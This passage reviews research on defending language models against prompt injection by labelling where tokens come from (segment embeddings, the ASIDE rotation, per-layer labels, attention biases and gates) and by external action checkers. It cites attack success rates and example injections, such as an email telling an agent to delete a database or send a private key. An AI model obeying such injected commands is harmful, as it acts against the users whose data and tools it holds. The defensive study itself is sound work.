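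$$E(t) + s_k,$$

where $E(t)$ is its usual initial vector and $s_k$ is the segment embedding for its label. In a model with 4,096-entry states, the four vectors add only 16,384 parameters.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions and then tried to make it print a certain word by adding a command to the end of the data. The attacks succeeded 49% of the time when special delimiter tokens marked the data, and 34% with segment embeddings. Training on examples of attacks brought both figures below 1%. When the attacker also put text at the beginning of the data, which the training examples hadn't done, the rates were 17% and 10%. General performance barely changed, but they acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

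### Rotating the data tokens

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. Instruction tokens keep their usual initial vectors. For a data token, the model takes the entries of the vector in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1).$$

Suppose "delete" has the vector (3, 1) in a model with two-entry states. In the user's request it enters the network as (3, 1), and in the email it enters rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 3). The two vectors are perpendicular because $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$. This gives the token two embeddings without adding parameters to the model. The rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between data tokens, so words with similar vectors stay close together. The model still needs fine-tuning so that its later layers learn to read the rotated vectors.

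A token's rotated vector can equal another token's unrotated vector. If "table" has the vector (−1, 3), then the first layer receives the same vector for "delete" in the email and "table" in the request. In the worst case, the vocabulary would have just four tokens, with the vectors (3, 1), (−1, 3), (−3, −1) and (1, −3). The rotation only permutes these vectors, so if all four tokens were equally common in both roles, we could not infer anything about a token's role from its initial vector alone.

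In general, token $a$ as data coincides with token $b$ as an instruction when

$$E(b) = R\,E(a),$$

where $R$ is the rotation. A token can coincide with itself only if its vector is zero. For any other pair, the equation fixes every entry of $E(b)$ once we know $E(a)$, so vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs, so almost every vocabulary avoids all coincidences. Segment embeddings have a similar exception, when $E(a) + s_{\text{data}} = E(b) + s_{\text{user}}$. Outside these exceptions, the impossibility argument for initial vectors no longer applies, because it relied on a word having the same vector in both channels.

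Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B and got the best separation at 90 degrees. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. Utility is the share of these instructions that the model obeys in the instruction part. The separation score is the share of those obeyed instructions that the model ignores in the data part. The training data contained no attacks.

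| Model | Separation, delimiters | Separation, segment embeddings | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, delimiters | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Two other models lost more utility as their separation improved. ASIDE raised Mistral 7B's separation by 44 points, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Llama 3.1 8B reached a separation of 83.1%, while its utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%.

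Across the six models, ASIDE cut the average success rate of injections hidden in emails, web pages and similar text from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set of attacks, the average fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The other four models averaged 50.2% with delimiters and 49.4% with ASIDE.

Segment embeddings gave almost no benefit on average against indirect attacks in these tests. For Llama 2 13B, the kinds of attacks Wu and colleagues had used succeeded 45.3% of the time with delimiters and 44.2% with segment embeddings. Both groups trained on versions of the same instruction dataset, so it isn't clear why only Wu and colleagues saw a large gain.

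ASIDE performed badly when Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to an agent in *Heads of Security*. Their ASIDE version of GPT-OSS-20B completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks, because it stopped producing usable tool calls. On a multiple-choice exam with five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 52.1%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the team included three of ASIDE's authors and tried several ways of adapting the method. However, the rotation itself may not be the cause, because the training data consisted of single-turn tasks.

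### Repeating the label at every layer

A label added only at the input might fade as later layers update the state. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add it again at every layer. If $h_{ij}$ is the state of token $i$ entering layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's label, the layer receives

$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} + s_j^{(k_i)}.$$

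Each layer learns its own vectors, so the label can take whatever form suits that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the method adds the label once more after the last layer. With three labels, this adds $33 \times 3 \times 4{,}096$, or about 400,000, parameters, which is 0.005% of the model.

Kariyappa and Suh trained every version of their models on examples of attacks. Handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time whether the models used delimiters, segment embeddings or layer-wise labels, too rarely to show which method was better. A stronger attack, which uses the model's gradients to optimise 100 tokens of text, revealed differences between the methods. The table gives this attack's success rate after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of good and bad answers.

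| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The layer-wise labels also did best after ordinary fine-tuning, with attacks succeeding between 4.1% and 22.6% of the time. The main loss in ordinary performance was a 4.2% drop in how often a judge preferred the answers of one Llama-3.1-8B version. All the attacks tried to produce the same short phrase in a single turn, and Kariyappa and Suh offer no formal guarantee against other attacks.

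Repeating the label at every layer doesn't fix the contamination that attention causes. A token in the user's follow-up message still gets the user's label at each layer, even after attention has copied information from the email into it.

### Using the label to limit attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, let the labels control which tokens can read which. Their provenance-aware transformer has four labels: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own text, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted external content. It adds a vector for the label to each token's initial vector, multiplied by a learned scale that helps the label survive normalisation. It also adds a bias to every attention score:

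$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors used to compute attention scores, $r_i$ is the label of the attending token, and $r_j$ is the label of the token it attends to. All layers and heads share one four-by-four table $B$. Before the safety training, Zhang and colleagues set $B_{1,3}$ and $B_{2,3}$ to a large negative number, $-\delta$, and the other entries to zero. This reduces how much the model's own tokens and the user's tokens attend to untrusted text. The reduction for the user's tokens limits the contamination of follow-up messages.

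Attention exponentiates the scores, so adding a bias of $-\delta$ to a score multiplies its weight by $e^{-\delta}$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If a head puts 70% of its weight on the user's request and 30% on the email, setting $\delta = 5$ for the email would cut its share to about 0.3%.

Attacks almost never succeeded against this design. On three collections unlike the training data, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded between 1.5% and 17.8% of the time after fine-tuning without the labels, and at most 0.03% of the time with them. Gradient-based attacks on LLaMA-3-8B succeeded about half the time against the original model and less than 2% of the time with this design.

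These results depend on unusually precise labels. In the training data and the main test set, only the injected words are labelled untrusted, while the document around them is labelled permitted, so the labels in effect already show where the attack is. A real email program can identify only the whole email as coming from outside, so it would have to label all of it untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate content as strongly as injected commands, which would prevent an agent from summarising the email.

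Their utility test doesn't measure this drawback, because it uses standalone requests without external documents. Depending on the model, a judge preferred the new version's answers to the original's between 43% and 61% of the time, where 50% means equal quality.

Shilov and colleagues give each attention head its own gates to avoid suppressing everything. A gate multiplies the head's attention from one channel to another by a learned factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.1 for the email and 1 for the request, the email's share in the example above falls from 30% to 4%. Another head can have a factor near 1 for the email and still carry the facts needed for a summary. In Llama-3.3-70B, training changes only the 46,080 gate values.

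They labelled all tool output as untrusted, which is closer to what real software could do. On AgentDojo, the gates cut the success rate of attacks on the Llama model from 23.1% to 0.9%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the model completed rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. Its accuracy on the exam with five worked examples fell only from 56.3% to 54.8%. But on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, task completion fell from 33.7% to 18.3%, so the gates sometimes block useful content.

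The gates can also stop a model from warning the user. In an email test, the undefended GPT-OSS-20B reported 11.0% of the injected commands, and the gated version reported 3.1%. The gated model's summary of the email is therefore less likely to mention the request to delete the database. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend more. With only the minority's gates switched on, the model reported 28.2% of the commands.

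### Whether behaviour follows the label

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* describes the challenge as making source labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". A label can be unforgeable and perfectly readable yet have little influence on what the model does.

Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half the prompts, they replaced the data with another instruction so that the probes couldn't rely on the words alone. The probes on ASIDE were 100% accurate at the initial vectors and stayed more accurate than those on the other models through the later layers. The probes on the model with segment embeddings also began at 100%, but their accuracy later fell to about that of the probes on the model with delimiters. This fits Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion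 that a label added at the input fades, although ASIDE's rotation evidently fades less.

Zverev and colleagues tested whether ASIDE's label affects behaviour by giving the injected words their unrotated vectors and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model then carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. The label therefore has a causal effect, but the model also obeyed some injections that were correctly labelled.

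Zhang and colleagues removed the attention bias from their trained models but kept the label vectors. Attacks on LLaMA-3-8B then succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, compared with 17% to 33% for the original model. The model mostly ignored the labels, which were still in the input. They conclude that suppression needs an explicit gate in the attention step. Their test doesn't show this, because the bias was present throughout safety training, so the rest of the network had little reason to learn to use the label. A fair test would train a model with the label vectors alone, and the results with layer-wise labels suggest such a model could do fairly well.

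Shilov and colleagues also applied Ye and colleagues' role probes to GPT-OSS-20B. With the gates, the probes identified tool output much more accurately, and the injected commands had lower Userness. But the gates treat untrusted tokens differently at every layer, so we would expect those tokens' states to carry some trace of the channel. The result therefore doesn't show that the improved perception caused the resistance to attacks.

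Attackers can still get past the gates. When an attacker model trained by trial and error rewrote the injections, its best success rate against GPT-OSS-20B was 97% without a defence and 10% with the gates. An attacker with access to the weights eventually exceeded a 50% success rate against the gated model, but needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended one. In these tests, the attacker found text that the model obeyed despite its label, without changing any labels.

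### Enforcing the source outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a secure agent needs a program that checks actions before they happen. Such a check doesn't depend on whether the model follows its instructions. They require three things of any separation between commands and data: text can't forge its classification, the system can check the classification before acting, and nothing classified as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands. The label designs can prevent forgery, but a network trained on examples can't guarantee that data will never trigger a reserved operation.

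Bhattarai and Vu treat the language model as an untrusted component that can only propose actions. Their design works as follows:

1. The model picks an action from a fixed list and fills in its details.
2. A conventional program allows or denies the action, using rules about the user's identity, the session and the source labels.
3. If the program allows the action, another piece of trusted software carries it out.

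Their example is a research assistant that can retrieve and summarise documents, write to memory and send emails. Its list of actions doesn't include deleting a database, so the model can't carry out the email's command even if it tries to. A subtler attacker might ask the assistant to email a private key to a stranger. Sending email is on the list, but the key is labelled "confidential", and the rules forbid sending confidential content until someone explicitly releases it. The design also keeps the component that reads untrusted documents separate from the one that can use powerful tools.

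If the checker is correct and every action has to pass through it, no wording can cause a forbidden action. Pant and colleagues likewise exempt external policy engines, hard attention masks and separate encoders from their impossibility result, which still covers soft segment markers.

The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, an injected command makes an assistant tell its user "You have no new emails." The assistant performs no forbidden action, so the checker has nothing to block. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit and distinguish authorisation from overall safety.

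Enforcement also has drawbacks in ordinary use. Bhattarai and Vu concede that the rules are hard to write, and strict rules will sometimes block legitimate work. For instance, one of their rules requires the user's confirmation before an agent reads confidential material if its latest input was untrusted. An assistant that alternates between outside emails and private files could ask for confirmation constantly. If every result inherits the labels of everything that contributed to it, more and more of the agent's work also becomes restricted until someone lifts the restrictions.

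They propose that a good system should wrongly block less than 5% of actions, lower task success by less than 10% and take less than 50 milliseconds to authorise an action, but they report no measurements for these targets. The delay would hardly matter when a model takes seconds to answer, so the blocked work is likely to be the bigger problem.

Bhattarai and Vu give two arguments against relying on trained separation. The stronger one is that attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough to steal a password. The other is that even a perfectly aligned model can't verify where a token came from, because its input doesn't contain that information. This argument is weak against the designs in this section, which put that information into the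 input.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. For an assistant that only summarises public web pages, a 1% failure rate means an occasional bad summary, and the results of Shilov and colleagues look good enough. Shilov and colleagues regard their gates as one part of a larger defence, and they describe cases where strict separation is the wrong policy, such as installing a software package, which requires the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. For an agent with access to a company's database, it seems sensible to put an external check on deletion and to use trained separation for the summaries, where the check can't help.
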